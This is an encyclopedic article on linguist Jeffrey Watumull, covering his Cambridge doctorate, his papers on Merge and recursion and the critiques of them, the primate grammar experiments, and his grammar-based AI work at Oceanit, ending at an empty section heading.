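# Jeffrey Watumull: from generative linguistics to directing AI at Oceanit

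## Training in linguistics at Cambridge, with links to Harvard and MIT

Jeffrey Watumull is an American linguist who directs artificial intelligence work at Oceanit, a technology company in Honolulu. He is best known outside linguistics for "The False Promise of ChatGPT", an essay he wrote with Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts for the New York Times in 2023. Roberts is a professor at the University of Cambridge, where Watumull earned his doctorate. Chomsky, for decades a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded generative grammar, the school of linguistics to which all three belong. Generative linguists treat a language as a finite set of rules in the mind that determines an unlimited set of structured sentences. Watumull's papers, his plans for AI at Oceanit and his objections to ChatGPT all start from that idea.

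### The education record

The earliest record of Watumull's training is a 2010 Cambridge master's thesis, *Merge as a Minimax Solution to the Optimization Problem of Generativity*, which he cites as his own in *The Computability and Computational Complexity of Generativity* (Watumull, 2012). In the same year he won a Gates Cambridge scholarship, an award for graduates from outside the United Kingdom endowed by the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. The scholarship's yearbook lists him as a new PhD student in linguistics at Christ's College (Gates Cambridge, 2010). His University of Cambridge faculty page, *Jeffrey Watumull*, gives his research interest as "mathematical biolinguistics", the search for mathematical properties that the syntax of all human languages shares, and for possible counterparts in other animals.

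Watumull's 2015 doctoral thesis is titled *The Linguistic Turing Machine*. *Rethinking universality* (Watumull and Chomsky, 2020) lists it in its references. So does Van Steene's *Minimax Feature Merge*, a 2021 Cambridge dissertation that extends the thesis and cites it by page.

The doctorate's supervisor is less certain, as no university record naming one has come to light. The best evidence is *Matthijs Vákár Internship Report*, written by a summer intern in the linguistics department, which describes Watumull as "a student of Prof. Ian Roberts and Prof. Noam Chomsky". The report is undated, but its reading list includes a paper from 2012. Roberts is the likelier formal supervisor, since he taught at Cambridge and published with Watumull during and just after the doctorate. The University of Cambridge's *Professor Ian Roberts* lists two joint papers, one from 2014 and "Leibnizian Linguistics"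 from 2015. Whether Chomsky, who was at a university on another continent, had any official role is unknown.

Biographies from Watumull's years at Oceanit list more places. University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Jeffrey Watumull* and Hawaii Book & Music Festival's *Jeffrey Watumull*, the latter from 2021, end with the same sentence, saying that he trained at Cambridge, MIT, Oxford and Harvard. The two probably come from a single text, so they count as one piece of evidence. Neither gives a degree, department or date for any of the four.

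Independent evidence supports the link to MIT. The 2012 paper on computability lists a Cambridge address, an MIT address covering both the Department of Linguistics and Philosophy and the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, and an MIT email account. The journal record for *A Turing Program for Linguistic Theory* (Watumull, 2012) lists the same two universities. *On recursion* (Watumull, Hauser and colleagues, 2014), a paper on what linguists should mean by that word, also gives an MIT affiliation, which must be Watumull's because the three co-authors worked elsewhere. These affiliations don't show that Watumull earned an MIT degree. Doctoral students often spend a year or two visiting a second university, and a long visit would explain all of this evidence.

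The biographies are the only evidence that Watumull studied at Oxford and Harvard. The Gates yearbook lists Cambridge as Watumull's only previous university, but this is only weak evidence against an earlier degree from either place, because another scholar's entry also lists a single university while the text beneath it mentions study at a second. The yearbook also doesn't establish where Watumull took a first degree. Marc Hauser, a co-author of several of the papers, worked at Harvard in the early 2000s but had left for a company called Risk-Eraser by 2014. Writing papers with a former Harvard professor is not evidence that Watumull studied there.

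### Rules, structures and the inborn part of language

In the internship report, Vákár sets out a counting argument for describing a language by rules. A possible sentence is any finite string of letters from a finite alphabet, and a possible language is any set of such sentences. There are as many possible languages as real numbers, which is an uncountable infinity. But children learn their language from a finite number of examples, so what they know must fit into a finite grammar, and there are only as many finite grammars as whole numbers. Almost all possible languages therefore have no finite grammar, and no child could learn them.

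A finite grammar can generate infinitely many sentences. Suppose one rule allows a sentence to consist of a name, the words "thinks that" and another sentence. The rule turns "Mary left" into "John thinks that Mary left", then into "Sue thinks that John thinks that Mary left", and so on without end. This is a simple case of recursion, in which a rule applies to its own earlier results.

Linguists in Chomsky's school call the rule system inside one person's mind an I-language, and they distinguish it from the set of sentences it determines. Watumull and colleagues explain the difference through arithmetic. Someone who can add has a finite procedure that fixes the answer to every sum, including sums nobody will ever work out, but does not have the infinite table of correct answers in their head. An I-language corresponds to the procedure. On this view, the sentences people speak or write are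 evidence about the I-language, much as a page of finished sums is evidence about how someone adds.

Since the 1990s Chomsky has tried to reduce the rules of grammar to as few operations as possible, and the main one is Merge. It takes two syntactic objects X and Y and forms the set {X, Y}, without changing either. Merge can then apply to the result. Merging "the" with "man" gives {the, man}, and merging "saw" with that gives {saw, {the, man}}. A set has no order, so {the, man} and {man, the} are the same object. Watumull and Chomsky take this literally. In their account, word order is peripheral and arises only when a speaker has to put the structure into sound or signs, one piece after another.

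What Merge adds to a mere string of words shows up in ambiguous sentences. Watumull and colleagues use "the boy saw the man with binoculars", which has two structures:

- {{the, boy}, {saw, {the, {man, {with, binoculars}}}}}
- {{the, boy}, {{saw, {the, man}}, {with, binoculars}}}

In the first, "with binoculars" combines with "man", so the man has the binoculars. In the second, "with binoculars" combines with the complete phrase "saw the man", so the boy is looking through them. Both have the same seven words in the same order. A grammar that only sorted strings into good and bad could correctly accept this one without capturing its two meanings. Linguists say that a grammar weakly generates strings and strongly generates structures, and Watumull and colleagues hold that only strong generation matters for the study of human language.

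Every set in the example has exactly two members. Watumull's early work tried to prove that this is necessary, though many linguists regard it as a convenient assumption. In the 2012 computability paper, Watumull argues roughly as follows. Suppose Merge could take any number of objects, n, at once. A procedure needs a way to determine when it has all its inputs, but if n is left open, the definition doesn't settle which objects belong to the phrase being built or when to stop. If n can grow with an endless input, the instructions become endless too, and a procedure with infinite instructions computes nothing. Merge with n fixed at two avoids both problems because it takes two objects, stops, and can then run again as often as needed. Watumull therefore predicts that every language builds its sentences out of pairs, and that no language has "flat" structure, in which several words hang side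 by side from one node.

He anticipates the objection that real sentences are always finite, so an infinite input is a straw man. He answers that linguists study the rule system as a mathematical object, leaving aside limits of time and memory, just as mathematicians do with multiplication. That is fair, but his argument doesn't rule out a version of Merge fixed at three objects, which would also halt. To exclude it, Watumull has to argue that merging more than two objects uses more resources than necessary, which is a weaker reason than impossibility. He also deliberately leaves language data aside and asks other linguists to reanalyse the apparent cases of flat structure.

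If all languages share Merge, someone has to explain why they look so different. Universal grammar is Chomsky's name for the inborn capacity for language that, on his theory, all humans share and that limits which languages they can acquire. Roberts's research concerns the variation that this capacity permits, and from 2011 to 2017, overlapping with Watumull's doctorate, he ran a large European project on how the options are organised. His proposal is that they form a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Watumull and Chomsky give the case of word order, where the "head" is the word that gives a phrase its type, such as the verb in a verb phrase:

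1. Does any phrase put its head last? If not, stop: the language is head-initial.
2. If so, do all phrases? If they do, stop: the language is head-final.
3. If not all, do phrases built around verbs? If they do, stop: the language is head-final in clauses only. Otherwise go on to narrower questions.

A child learning English, where the verb comes before its object ("read books"), needs only the first question, while a child learning Japanese, where the verb comes last, needs two. The child never compares whole grammars, which would be slow. Watumull and Chomsky present this as an ideal and admit that many challenges remain in showing how close real children come to it. Other linguists, including Daniel Everett and Stephen Levinson, doubt that languages have so much in common.

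In 2002, Hauser, Chomsky and the psychologist W. Tecumseh Fitch gave the name "narrow language faculty" to the part of the language capacity that is unique to humans and to language. Telling speech sounds apart does not qualify, because other animals can do it. The Harvard Gazette (2002) reported that the three placed themselves between two older theories, one in which language grew out of bird song, dolphin whistles and monkey hoots over hundreds of millions of years, and another in which it is a purely human adaptation with no forerunners. They proposed that most of the capacity is old and shared with other animals, and that the new, human part is recursion, the ability to take {the, man}, build {saw, {the, man}} from it, and repeat the step on the result.

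### The linguistic Turing machine

Watumull's thesis title refers to the device that Alan Turing described in 1936 to define what it means to compute something. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite program and an unlimited tape divided into squares. A head reads one square at a time, and the program determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. For example, a machine needs only two rules to add one to a number written as a row of strokes. If the square contains a stroke, the head moves right, and if the square is blank, it writes a stroke and the machine halts. The same two rules work for a row of any length. Roberts's questions about word order form the same sort of program, with a branch at each answer.

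In Van Steene's summary of the thesis, the machine has a set of states, a set of symbols, a table of transitions, and markers for start and halt. Its symbols are words and the sets built from them, and it computes the function Merge. The machine writes each new set on the tape, where the next step can use it, so the tape supplies the memory that recursion needs. Watumull also shows how to derive the whole numbers from repeated Merge.

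The claim that a Turing machine can do grammar is weak on its own, because Turing machines can carry out any computation. Watumull and Chomsky quote Chomsky's 1963 warning that an arbitrary Turing machine is "too unstructured to serve as a grammar". The theory's content has to come from the restriction to Merge and from evidence that human languages obey it.

More boldly, the thesis also adopts the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that physical reality is a mathematical structure, and adds that the human language faculty is one too. Van Steene, who is sympathetic, calls Tegmark's view "a somewhat extreme position" and argues that most of the linguistics does not depend on it. Christina Behme published an objection to the philosophical side in 2015, and six years later Van Steene could find no public reply. Watumull had conceded in 2013 that his assumptions about what kind of thing a language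 is were not typical of the field. Most researchers in biolinguistics study how brains carry out language and how it evolved, whereas Watumull studies language as a program, independent of the hardware that runs it.

Watumull had that preference from the start of his doctorate. The statement in the 2010 yearbook, which Gates Cambridge's *Jeffrey Watumull* repeats almost word for word, opens with Galileo's remark that the book of the universe is in the language of mathematics. It then gives the goal of the research as discovering the mathematical laws that arose in human evolution and govern the generative power of language. Others have since applied heavier mathematics to the same problem. In *Mathematical Structure of Syntactic Merge* (2023), Matilde Marcolli, Chomsky and Robert Berwick give an algebraic account of Merge and of how its unordered structures turn into ordered sentences. One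 question they leave for future study is whether Merge is the solution to an optimisation problem, as Watumull asserted in the title of his 2010 master's thesis.

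## What recursion means: papers with Hauser, Hornstein, Roberts and Berwick

In 2002 Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch proposed that recursion is the part of language that only humans have. Many readers took "recursion" to mean embedding, which is putting one phrase or sentence inside another, as in "Sue thinks that Mary left". On that reading, a human language without embedding would count against the proposal, and so would an animal that could handle embedding. In "On recursion" (January 2014), Watumull, Hauser, Roberts and Norbert Hornstein, a linguist at the University of Maryland, argue that critics who looked for such cases had the wrong concept. They say that recursion is a property of a procedure, regardless of which sentences it produces, and that every human language has it by three mathematical criteria.

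### Three criteria

The authors call their first criterion computability, meaning that a recursive system needs a finite set of rules rather than a list of results. The rules of a Turing machine determine what it would do with any input, including inputs it never receives.

The authors therefore distinguish generating a set from producing it. Turing described a machine that computes the digits of π. Suppose its tape has room for only two digits after the decimal point. The machine can write no more than 3.14, but its rules determine that the next digit is 1, and with more tape the same program would write it. In the authors' terms, the machine generates the whole infinite expansion and produces a short piece of it. They say the same of a speaker's grammar and the sentences the speaker utters.

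The next criterion, definition by induction, means that the procedure computes a new value from values it already has. The authors add that it reuses these earlier results to build increasingly complex structures. Their last criterion is mathematical induction, by which they mean the step from the finite to the unbounded. The procedure can always build something bigger, just as there is always a next whole number.

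Merge illustrates all three. Once it has formed {X, Y}, it can combine that set with Z to form {Z, {X, Y}}, then add W to get {W, {Z, {X, Y}}}. One finite rule builds every set, each result can go back in as an input, and there is no last step. The authors see no reason why X and Y should not be whole sentences, in which case Merge would build paragraphs and conversations too. They argue from parsimony, since they know of no evidence for a separate operation, but admit that the idea needs much more work.

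### Languages with limits on embedding

Daniel Everett, who has studied the Amazonian language Pirahã for decades, says its sentences are strictly limited to a verb with the parts it requires, at most one modifier for each part, and one or two further phrases. Stephen Levinson cites Kayardild, an Australian language in which a case ending stops embedding after one level. He concludes that unlimited embedding is a poor candidate for the central feature of human language.

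Watumull and colleagues answer that a cap on the output is not evidence about the procedure. If a system of arithmetic could write only two decimal places, π would still have infinitely many. They also borrow a comparison from the linguist Kenneth Hale, who observed that Walbiri, another Australian language, has no conventional number words. Its speakers still have the principle behind counting, so the gap is trivial to fill. Everyone in the dispute, including Everett, accepts that speakers can extend a conversation or story without limit.

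This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Pirahã refutes a claim about human capacities. Infants can acquire whichever language they grow up with, and some languages embed freely, so people must have the capacity even if their own language doesn't use it.

The authors also make a stronger claim, that the grammar of Pirahã sentences is itself recursive even if Everett has described it correctly. Their argument for this is weaker. They reason that the possible sentences, though finite in number, are too many to list, so a recursive procedure must generate them. But a template with slots for a noun, a verb and an optional adjective, filled from a few thousand words, would also give more sentences than anyone could write down, and it never takes a finished phrase or sentence as an input. The authors say that Pirahã phrases do go back in as inputs, but this doesn't follow from the limits Everett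 describes.

Readers of Hornstein's blog post *More on recursion* (2014), which announced the paper, had trouble with the same passage. One asked how the authors could know that the Pirahã procedure was more than a simple loop.

The argument also risks making recursion universal by definition. Nicholas Evans and Levinson wrote that some features are universal by definition, because linguists would not call anything without them a language. Watumull and colleagues expect some critics to discount recursion as one of these features. They reply that finding the right definition of language is an empirical discovery, like finding out what life is. That is reasonable, as long as evidence could show the definition to be wrong.

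### Lobina's reply

In May 2014 the same journal published a short, hostile response, *When linguists talk mathematical logic* (Lobina, 2014). It calls the account of recursion "wholly mistaken" and traces the error to a quotation from the logician Kurt Gödel.

Watumull and colleagues derive their three criteria from a passage that Gödel wrote in 1931. In the passage, Gödel describes a finite list of functions ending with the one that the mathematician wants to define. Every function on the list has to satisfy at least one of these conditions:

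- it is a constant
- it is the successor function, which adds 1 to a number
- it results from an earlier function on the list by substitution
- two earlier functions on the list define it recursively

"On recursion" leaves out constants and substitution when it quotes Gödel's definition. The remaining conditions seem to be properties that all recursive functions share, but Gödel was giving alternative ways for a function to get onto the list. He was also defining only one class of recursive functions, which mathematicians now call primitive recursive. The finite list can't refer to Turing machines, because Turing didn't describe them until 1936.

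For Lobina, what makes a definition recursive is that it refers to itself. The standard example is the factorial of a number n, written n!, which is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. The definition has a base case, 1! = 1, and a recursive step for larger numbers, n! = n × (n − 1)!. To work out 4!, the rule calls on itself until it reaches the base case:

4! = 4 × 3! = 4 × 3 × 2! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24

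Lobina uses this to argue against the idea that definition by induction builds structure. Computing 4! requires the value of 3!, which is 6, but the result, 24, is just a number, and 6 is not a part of it in the way that {the, man} is a part of {saw, {the, man}}. Merge builds hierarchical structures because it forms sets, and a recursive rule that does something else, such as multiplying, needn't build any.

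Watumull and colleagues come close to conceding this in their remarks on animals. Some animals find their way home by adding up their movements, using each total in the next sum. The authors don't count this as equivalent to linguistic recursion because the result is only another distance and direction, with no hierarchy inside it, so they evidently require hierarchy as well as the reuse of each result.

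Lobina's other main objection concerns mathematical induction, which is a method of proof. To prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², one checks that the claim holds for n = 1 and shows that whenever it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. The proof covers infinitely many numbers but doesn't generate them, and induction isn't another name for unboundedness.

Finally, Lobina points out that a Turing machine computes without any self-reference. It reads a square, acts and moves on. Turing machines and recursive definitions can compute the same functions, but they do it differently. Someone made a similar objection under Hornstein's post, and a long reply quoted Gödel's praise of Turing's machines as the right analysis of a mechanical procedure. Those quotations support treating the two as equivalent for many purposes in logic, but they help "On recursion" less than they seem to. "On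 recursion" insists that the procedure matters and the output doesn't, and by that standard two procedures with the same output can still be different.

Much of the paper still holds. Recursion is not the same as embedding, and you can't tell from a sample of sentences what procedure produced them. Lobina's definition supports both points because it also places recursion in the rule. Merge passes Lobina's test as well, because words are the base case and any two objects already built can form another. Lobina also grants that the three properties matter for a theory of language.

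The claim that these three properties are the standard mathematical definition of recursion, necessary and sufficient, is wrong. Without it, the conclusion that the grammars of all languages are recursive does not follow from mathematics. That conclusion is a hypothesis about people that needs evidence.

### Tamarins and baboons

The claim that recursion is unique to humans also needs evidence from other species. Fitch and Hauser reported the best-known early experiment in *Computational Constraints on Syntactic Processing in a Nonhuman Primate* (2004). They played strings of meaningless syllables to cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. A woman spoke the A syllables and a man the B syllables. One group heard the voices alternate, ABAB or ABABAB, a pattern written (AB)ⁿ. The other group heard all the A syllables before an equal number of B syllables, AABB or AAABBB,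 written AⁿBⁿ. To follow the alternating pattern, a listener only has to know what may come next. The general AⁿBⁿ pattern also requires a way to match the number of Bs to the number of As.

The monkeys heard 60 strings repeated for 20 minutes one evening. The next morning each monkey heard eight new strings, four that fitted its pattern and four that broke it. Observers scored from video how often it looked towards the loudspeaker, because a monkey that has learned a pattern should look more often when a string breaks it. Students heard the same strings for under three minutes and judged whether the new ones were the same or different.

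| Pattern heard | Monkeys looked when a string broke the pattern | Monkeys looked when a string fitted | Students' correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (AB)ⁿ | 72% | 34% | 93% |
| AⁿBⁿ | 29% | 31% | 85% |

The monkeys evidently learned the alternating pattern but not the other. Fitch and Hauser suggest that the ability to process hierarchical structure may have been a critical step in the evolution of language, but they ask for tests with other methods and species before anyone draws broad conclusions.

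The students' success is hard to interpret. Perruchet and Rey repeated the human half of the experiment in *Does the mastery of center-embedded linguistic structures distinguish humans from nonhuman primates?* Their subjects also learned the AⁿBⁿ strings, but without using the embedded structure. A listener could tell AAABBB from ABABAB just by noticing how often the voice changes, which is once in the first and five times in the second. This also makes the monkeys' failure less informative, since they may have missed a simple cue rather than a hierarchy.

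In *Centre-embedded structures are a by-product of associative learning and working memory constraints*, Rey, Perruchet and Fagot (2012) trained baboons to link visual shapes in pairs, so that after shape a1 the animal would choose b1, and after a2 it would choose b2. When they then showed a1 followed by a2, the baboons tended to choose b2 and then b1, which gives the order a1 a2 b2 b1. Linguists call this structure, with one pair inside the other, centre-embedding. It also occurs in "the antelope the lion ate ran", where "the lion ate" interrupts "the antelope ran". Rey and colleagues suggest that human recursion may come partly or even entirely from memory limits that other primates share, and that humans may differ mainly in having more working memory.

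In their reply, *Conceptual and Methodological Problems with Comparative Work on Artificial Language Learning* (2014), Watumull, Hauser and Berwick repeat the point that centre-embedding is not recursion. Their stronger objection is that the baboons' task was finite. With six pairs of shapes, there were only 30 possible sequences of two different pairs, too few to require a grammar.

*Comparative evolutionary approaches to language*, an earlier draft by the same three authors, describes a mechanism that would be enough to explain the baboons' choices. Seeing a1 makes the animal expect b1, and this expectation starts to fade. Seeing a2 then makes it expect b2. The expectation of b2 is stronger because it is more recent, so the animal chooses b2 first and then b1. Strong links of this kind would be unsurprising after an average of 53,349 training repetitions per baboon.

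That explanation fits the data with fewer assumptions. In *What baboons can (not) tell us about natural language grammars*, Poletiek, Fitz and Bocanegra (2016) independently reached a similar one, in which the animals respond to the most recent shape first. Rey and colleagues also wanted a simple mechanism, but Watumull and colleagues disagree with them about whether a similar mechanism lies behind human grammar. Watumull and colleagues rely on a comparison with arithmetic. Someone who knows how to multiply can handle larger numbers when given pencil and paper, without learning new rules, while someone who has memorised a table of answers can't go beyond it. They argue that human performance with complicated sentences also improves with more time and external memory, that nobody has shown this for baboons, and that it isn't obvious how anyone would test it.

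*Baboons (Papio papio) Process a Context-Free but Not a Context-Sensitive Grammar* reports a later experiment in which fourteen baboons followed a moving target on a touchscreen. They slowed down when the target broke a mirror pattern, in which the second half of a sequence reverses the first, but not when it broke a pattern in which the second half repeats the first. Humans learned both patterns. A mirror pattern is at the same level of complexity as AⁿBⁿ, so the tamarins' failure may not generalize to other nonhuman primates.

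None of this meets the standard in "On recursion", which requires an animal to show all three properties without training. The animal would have to combine symbols by rule, reuse the results in a hierarchy, and go on indefinitely past the examples it had met, for instance by counting beyond the numbers it had learned. The paper says that showing this will take far cleverer methods than researchers now have. The uniqueness claim is therefore testable in principle, but the experiments so far have done little to test it.

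Watumull and Hauser soon became pessimistic about research on language evolution as a whole. They wrote *The mystery of language evolution* (Hauser, Yang and colleagues, 2014) with six others, including Chomsky, Berwick and the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Its main conclusions, as *Mother Schema, Obstetric Dilemma, and the Origin of Behavioral Modernity* lists them, are that animal studies offer virtually no relevant parallels to human language, that fossils and artefacts don't reveal how early humans computed anything, that genetics is far from connecting genes to linguistic processes, and that nobody has tested the existing models against evidence. These gaps are real, but if the evidence can't show how language evolved, it can't support the authors' own proposal that recursion was the decisive step either.

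In 2017 Hauser and Watumull published a paper on a "universal generative faculty". Hauser had sketched a similar idea years earlier in *A universal grammar of mental life*, an essay for the website Edge, which proposes that a few simple computations underlie language, music, mathematics, art and morality. "On recursion" had left open whether recursive rules arose for language and later spread to other kinds of thought, or were general from the start. If they were general from the start, recursion may still be unique to humans, but it isn't unique to language, so the narrow language faculty would no longer include recursion, its main component.

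### Leibniz's operation and Merge

In "Leibnizian Linguistics", an essay in Gallego and Ott's collection *50 Years Later* (2015), Roberts and Watumull argue that Merge has a precursor in the work of the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. Leibniz used the sign ⊕ for an operation that combines terms into a single term. As with Merge, order makes no difference, so X ⊕ Y is the same as Y ⊕ X. Roberts and Watumull claim that ⊕, once restricted to two terms, "describes Merge exactly". They then apply Leibniz's principle that things with all the same properties are the same thing, and conclude that Merge is Leibniz's operation, which they nickname "Lerge".

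Eight years later the linguist Hans-Martin Gärtner objected that the two differ in a property called associativity. As Gärtner (2023), in *Merge vs. "Lerge"*, explains, an operation is associative if grouping makes no difference:

(A ⊕ B) ⊕ C = A ⊕ (B ⊕ C)

Addition is associative, since (2 + 3) + 4 and 2 + (3 + 4) are both 9. Leibniz's ⊕ is too, on the usual reconstruction, because Leibniz was combining concepts. If someone is arrogant, old and cunning, it doesn't matter which two qualities are combined first. Merge is not associative. Leibniz is the object of the verb in {Chomsky, {admires, Leibniz}}, but Chomsky is the object in {{Chomsky, admires}, Leibniz}. "On recursion" itself depends on this property of Merge. It explains the two meanings of "the boy saw the man with binoculars" by two groupings of the same words, and an associative operation would not distinguish them.

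Watumull and Roberts (2023) replied in August, in *Rebuttal to "Merge Is Not 'Lerge'"*, that Merge generates every possible grouping, so both structures exist, and that the difference in meaning comes from outside Merge. Neither point answers the objection. As Gärtner (2023) replied in October, in *Eademne Sunt?*, associativity requires the two groupings to be equal, not just to exist. Subtraction, for example, isn't associative even though arithmetic contains both groupings, because (8 − 4) − 2 is 2 and 8 − (4 − 2) is 6. The two structures also differ regardless of meaning, because sets are equal only if they have the same members, and {{X, Y}, Z} has Z as a member while {X, {Y, Z}} does not.

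Watumull and Roberts have a better historical argument. Leibniz never stated associativity as a rule, and they suggest that "perhaps Leibniz knew what he was doing". Gärtner had already conceded that Leibniz never stated the rule in the published version of the criticism, and says that the rebuttal answered an earlier draft. Gärtner argues from Leibniz's practice, since he left out brackets in longer sums and several of his proofs need associativity to work.

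Even if Leibniz intended a non-associative operation, another of its rules conflicts with Merge. In Leibniz's system A ⊕ A = A, so adding a term to itself changes nothing. Watumull and Roberts accept this rule and say it corresponds to applying Merge to a single item, which yields the successor function and with it the whole numbers. But Merge applied to 0 and 0 gives the set {0}, which is different from 0. If it gave 0, as Leibniz's rule requires, repeating it would never produce another number.

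The claim of identity therefore fails. Watumull and Roberts say in closing that a misreading of Leibniz wouldn't damage their analysis, because they read the past for ideas they can use now, more like an art lover looking at old paintings than an art historian. That is a defensible way to read Leibniz, and Gärtner agrees that Leibniz's dream of a calculus for reasoning has much in common with Chomsky's programme. But such a similarity is far less than Roberts and Watumull claimed in 2015.

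## At Oceanit: a plan for AI built on grammar

By August 2015, the year of his thesis, Watumull was working for Oceanit in Honolulu. The company was founded on Oahu in 1985 and sells research and engineering in fields including energy, aerospace and defense. Its slogan is "Mind to Market", which according to Oceanit's *About Us* means turning fundamental science into something people can use. Much of the company's AI is ordinary machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data. Oceanit uses it for tasks such as predicting pipeline blockages and modeling the atmosphere. Watumull's project there is an AI that starts from the rules of grammar.

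### Positions at Oceanit and Cambridge

The earliest dated evidence of Watumull's job at Oceanit is a radio appearance. Oceanit announced that Watumull, a "senior scientist", and Chris Sullivan, the company's strategic director, had discussed "strong AI" on Hawaiʻi Public Radio on Wednesday, August 26. The notice gives no year, but the programme's listing, Bytemarks Café's *Episode 365* (2015), and the station's page, Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Artificial Intelligence in Hawaii* (2015), both date the broadcast to 2015.

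In 2018 his title was Artificial Intelligence Lead. The earliest dated use of his better-known title, Chief Philosophy Officer and Director of AI, is in a 2021 Hawaii Book & Music Festival biography. Oceanit still called him Chief Philosophy Officer in April 2024, in *Philosopher Immanuel Kant turns 300*, which includes a passage from Watumull and Chomsky (2024). The latest dated evidence that he works at the company is his paper *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* (2024), published in a journal on October 31, 2024, which lists Oceanit and Cambridge's linguistics department as his affiliations but gives no job title.

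According to the festival biography and a similar one from the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, Watumull is also an affiliated professor at Cambridge and co-founded the Cambridge Institute for Exo Language, which studies what language might be like on other planets. The 2024 paper confirms a connection with the department, but the title of professor appears only in the biographies. Cambridge Language Sciences' *How different could alien language and intelligence be from ours?* sets the institute's founding in 2022, with Roberts as the sole founder and Watumull as one of four speakers at the first meeting. But the festival biography already listed Watumull as co-founder in 2021. Perhaps he and Roberts planned the institute together before it formally existed, but that is not in any Cambridge source.

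### The work with Chomsky

In July 2021 Chomsky gave an online talk for Oceanit to an audience of nearly 400. In its report of the event, Oceanit said it had been working with him for "around five years" on an AI based on linguistics, which puts the start at about 2016. By then Watumull and Chomsky had already co-authored the 2014 paper on language evolution, and in 2017 they and Roberts presented "Economy in grammar learning" at MIT. Oceanit has not explained what Chomsky contributed to the AI itself, as opposed to the theory behind it.

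The two have also announced a book, *Life, Information, Language, Intelligence*. Watumull gave a talk with that title at the exo-language institute's first meeting, on October 22, 2022. Five days later he and Chomsky discussed the book, which Oceanit's *Noam Chomsky & Jeffrey Watumull* (2022) called "forthcoming". It was to offer four conjectures about whether humans are alone in the universe and whether machines can think. The University of Hawaiʻi biography, probably from the same event, lists Watumull as the book's co-author but doesn't mention that it was unfinished.

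The book does not appear to have come out. A chapter with nearly the same title, "A minimalist prolegomenon to life, information, language, intelligence", is the last in *The Cambridge Handbook of Minimalism and its Applications* (2026). One bookseller expected the handbook on July 31, 2026, but another gave November 30 and listed it as unavailable, so the chapter may not have come out either.

In his 2024 paper, Watumull quotes a passage from the chapter proposing that life is where information is densest, intelligence is where life is densest, and language is where intelligence is densest. It concludes that anyone interested in the laws of information should study language. It's hard to know what would count as evidence against this proposal, because the passage includes no way to measure the density of life or intelligence.

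### Would aliens use Merge?

On May 26, 2018, Watumull presented a paper with Chomsky and Roberts at a Los Angeles symposium organised by METI International, a group that wants to send messages to the planets of nearby stars. The three argued that an extraterrestrial grammar would very likely rest on Merge too. According to Mental Floss' *Linguists Say We Might Be Able to Communicate With Aliens*, they expected grammar to be a smaller obstacle than the channel in which aliens express it. Watumull was also confident that an alien language would have nouns, verbs and clauses.

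Chomsky used to think the opposite. In a 1983 interview quoted in Universe Today's *Language in the Cosmos I*, he called it "highly likely" that an alien language would violate universal grammar. He said humans couldn't learn such a language as a child learns English and would have to study it slowly over generations, as they study physics. He reasoned that the human language faculty is one of many possible ones, and that evolution elsewhere would have taken a different path.

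Universe Today explains the change of mind by comparing language to eyes. Octopus and human eyes evolved separately but are much alike, because the laws of optics allow only one good way to build an eye that sees sharply. If the laws of computation likewise allow only one good way to build unlimited sentences, evolution on other planets should produce it too.

Gonzalo Munévar, a speaker at the same symposium, disagreed with this optimism. He argued that creatures with different senses and minds would not arrive at similar scientific theories, or even similar mathematics. If he is right about mathematics, the case for a shared grammar fails too, since it assumes that everyone discovers the same laws of computation. Jeffrey Punske and Bridget Samuels, two linguists who mostly agreed with Watumull, were more careful about the details, noting that some linguists doubt whether nouns and verbs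 are universal even among human languages. Space Daily's *Linguists gather in L.A. to ponder the Language of ET* (2018) reported that Sheri Wells-Jensen, who chaired the day, had given college students a series of puzzles that showed how wildly human and alien assumptions might diverge.

The comparison with eyes needs a counterpart to optics. Watumull and Chomsky try to supply one in "Rethinking universality", their 2020 chapter in a volume honouring Roberts.

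### Grammar as a short program

The chapter starts from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's idea that a scientific theory is like a computer program whose output is the data. The program explains the data only if it is shorter than the data. A million digits that repeat 01 can be compressed to an instruction to print "01" half a million times. The results of a million coin tosses can almost never be compressed much, so there is no pattern to explain. By the same standard, a grammar is a theory of a language only if it is shorter than a list of the sentences it generates. Watumull and Chomsky use "simplicity" to mean this kind of compression.

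Simplicity alone isn't enough, since a very short program may do very little. They therefore borrow a notion of economy from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who compared ideas to engines. The most economical one "accomplishes most by using least".

They apply this to how children learn. In the 1960s Chomsky supposed that a child compares the grammars that fit what it hears and picks the simplest, as scored by an inborn rule. Roberts's sequence of yes-or-no questions makes the comparison unnecessary. Watumull and Chomsky write the sequence for word order as a program for a Turing machine, which outputs one digit for each answer. It writes 1 if the answer settles the word order and the machine can halt, and 0 if it must go on to the next question.

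| Type of language | Does any phrase put its head last? | Do all phrases? | Do phrases built around verbs? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-initial | No: 1, halt | | | 1 |
| Head-final | Yes: 0, go on | Yes: 1, halt | | 01 |
| Head-final in clauses only | Yes: 0, go on | No: 0, go on | Yes: 1, halt | 001 |

The digits record how long the machine had to run. They don't stand for yes and no, since "no" gives 1 at the first question and 0 at the second. English comes out as 1 and Japanese as 01, and a language with more exceptions gets a longer string. Watumull and Chomsky like this because it gives the child a preference for simple, general rules without a gene for that preference. A learner who stops when the questions run out will end up with the shortest description.

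This depends on which question comes first. If the machine started by checking whether any phrase puts its head *first*, Japanese would come out as 1 and English as 01. Roberts's theory bases its order of questions on the claim that learners assume as few grammatical features as they can, and it treats head-final order as the extra feature. These claims need evidence from languages and children. The binary code can't show that English has simpler word order than Japanese, because the choice of first question already assumes it.

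The chapter also argues for working in pairs. A function with many inputs can always be replaced by a chain of two-input functions. To add three numbers, for instance, you add two of them and then add the third. Functions with only one input can't do this, so two is the smallest number of inputs that is enough. This is a better reason for limiting Merge to pairs than Watumull's 2012 argument about procedures that never halt. But it is only a reason to expect pairs in an efficient system, and whether the human mind is that efficient remains an open question.

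### The simplest machines

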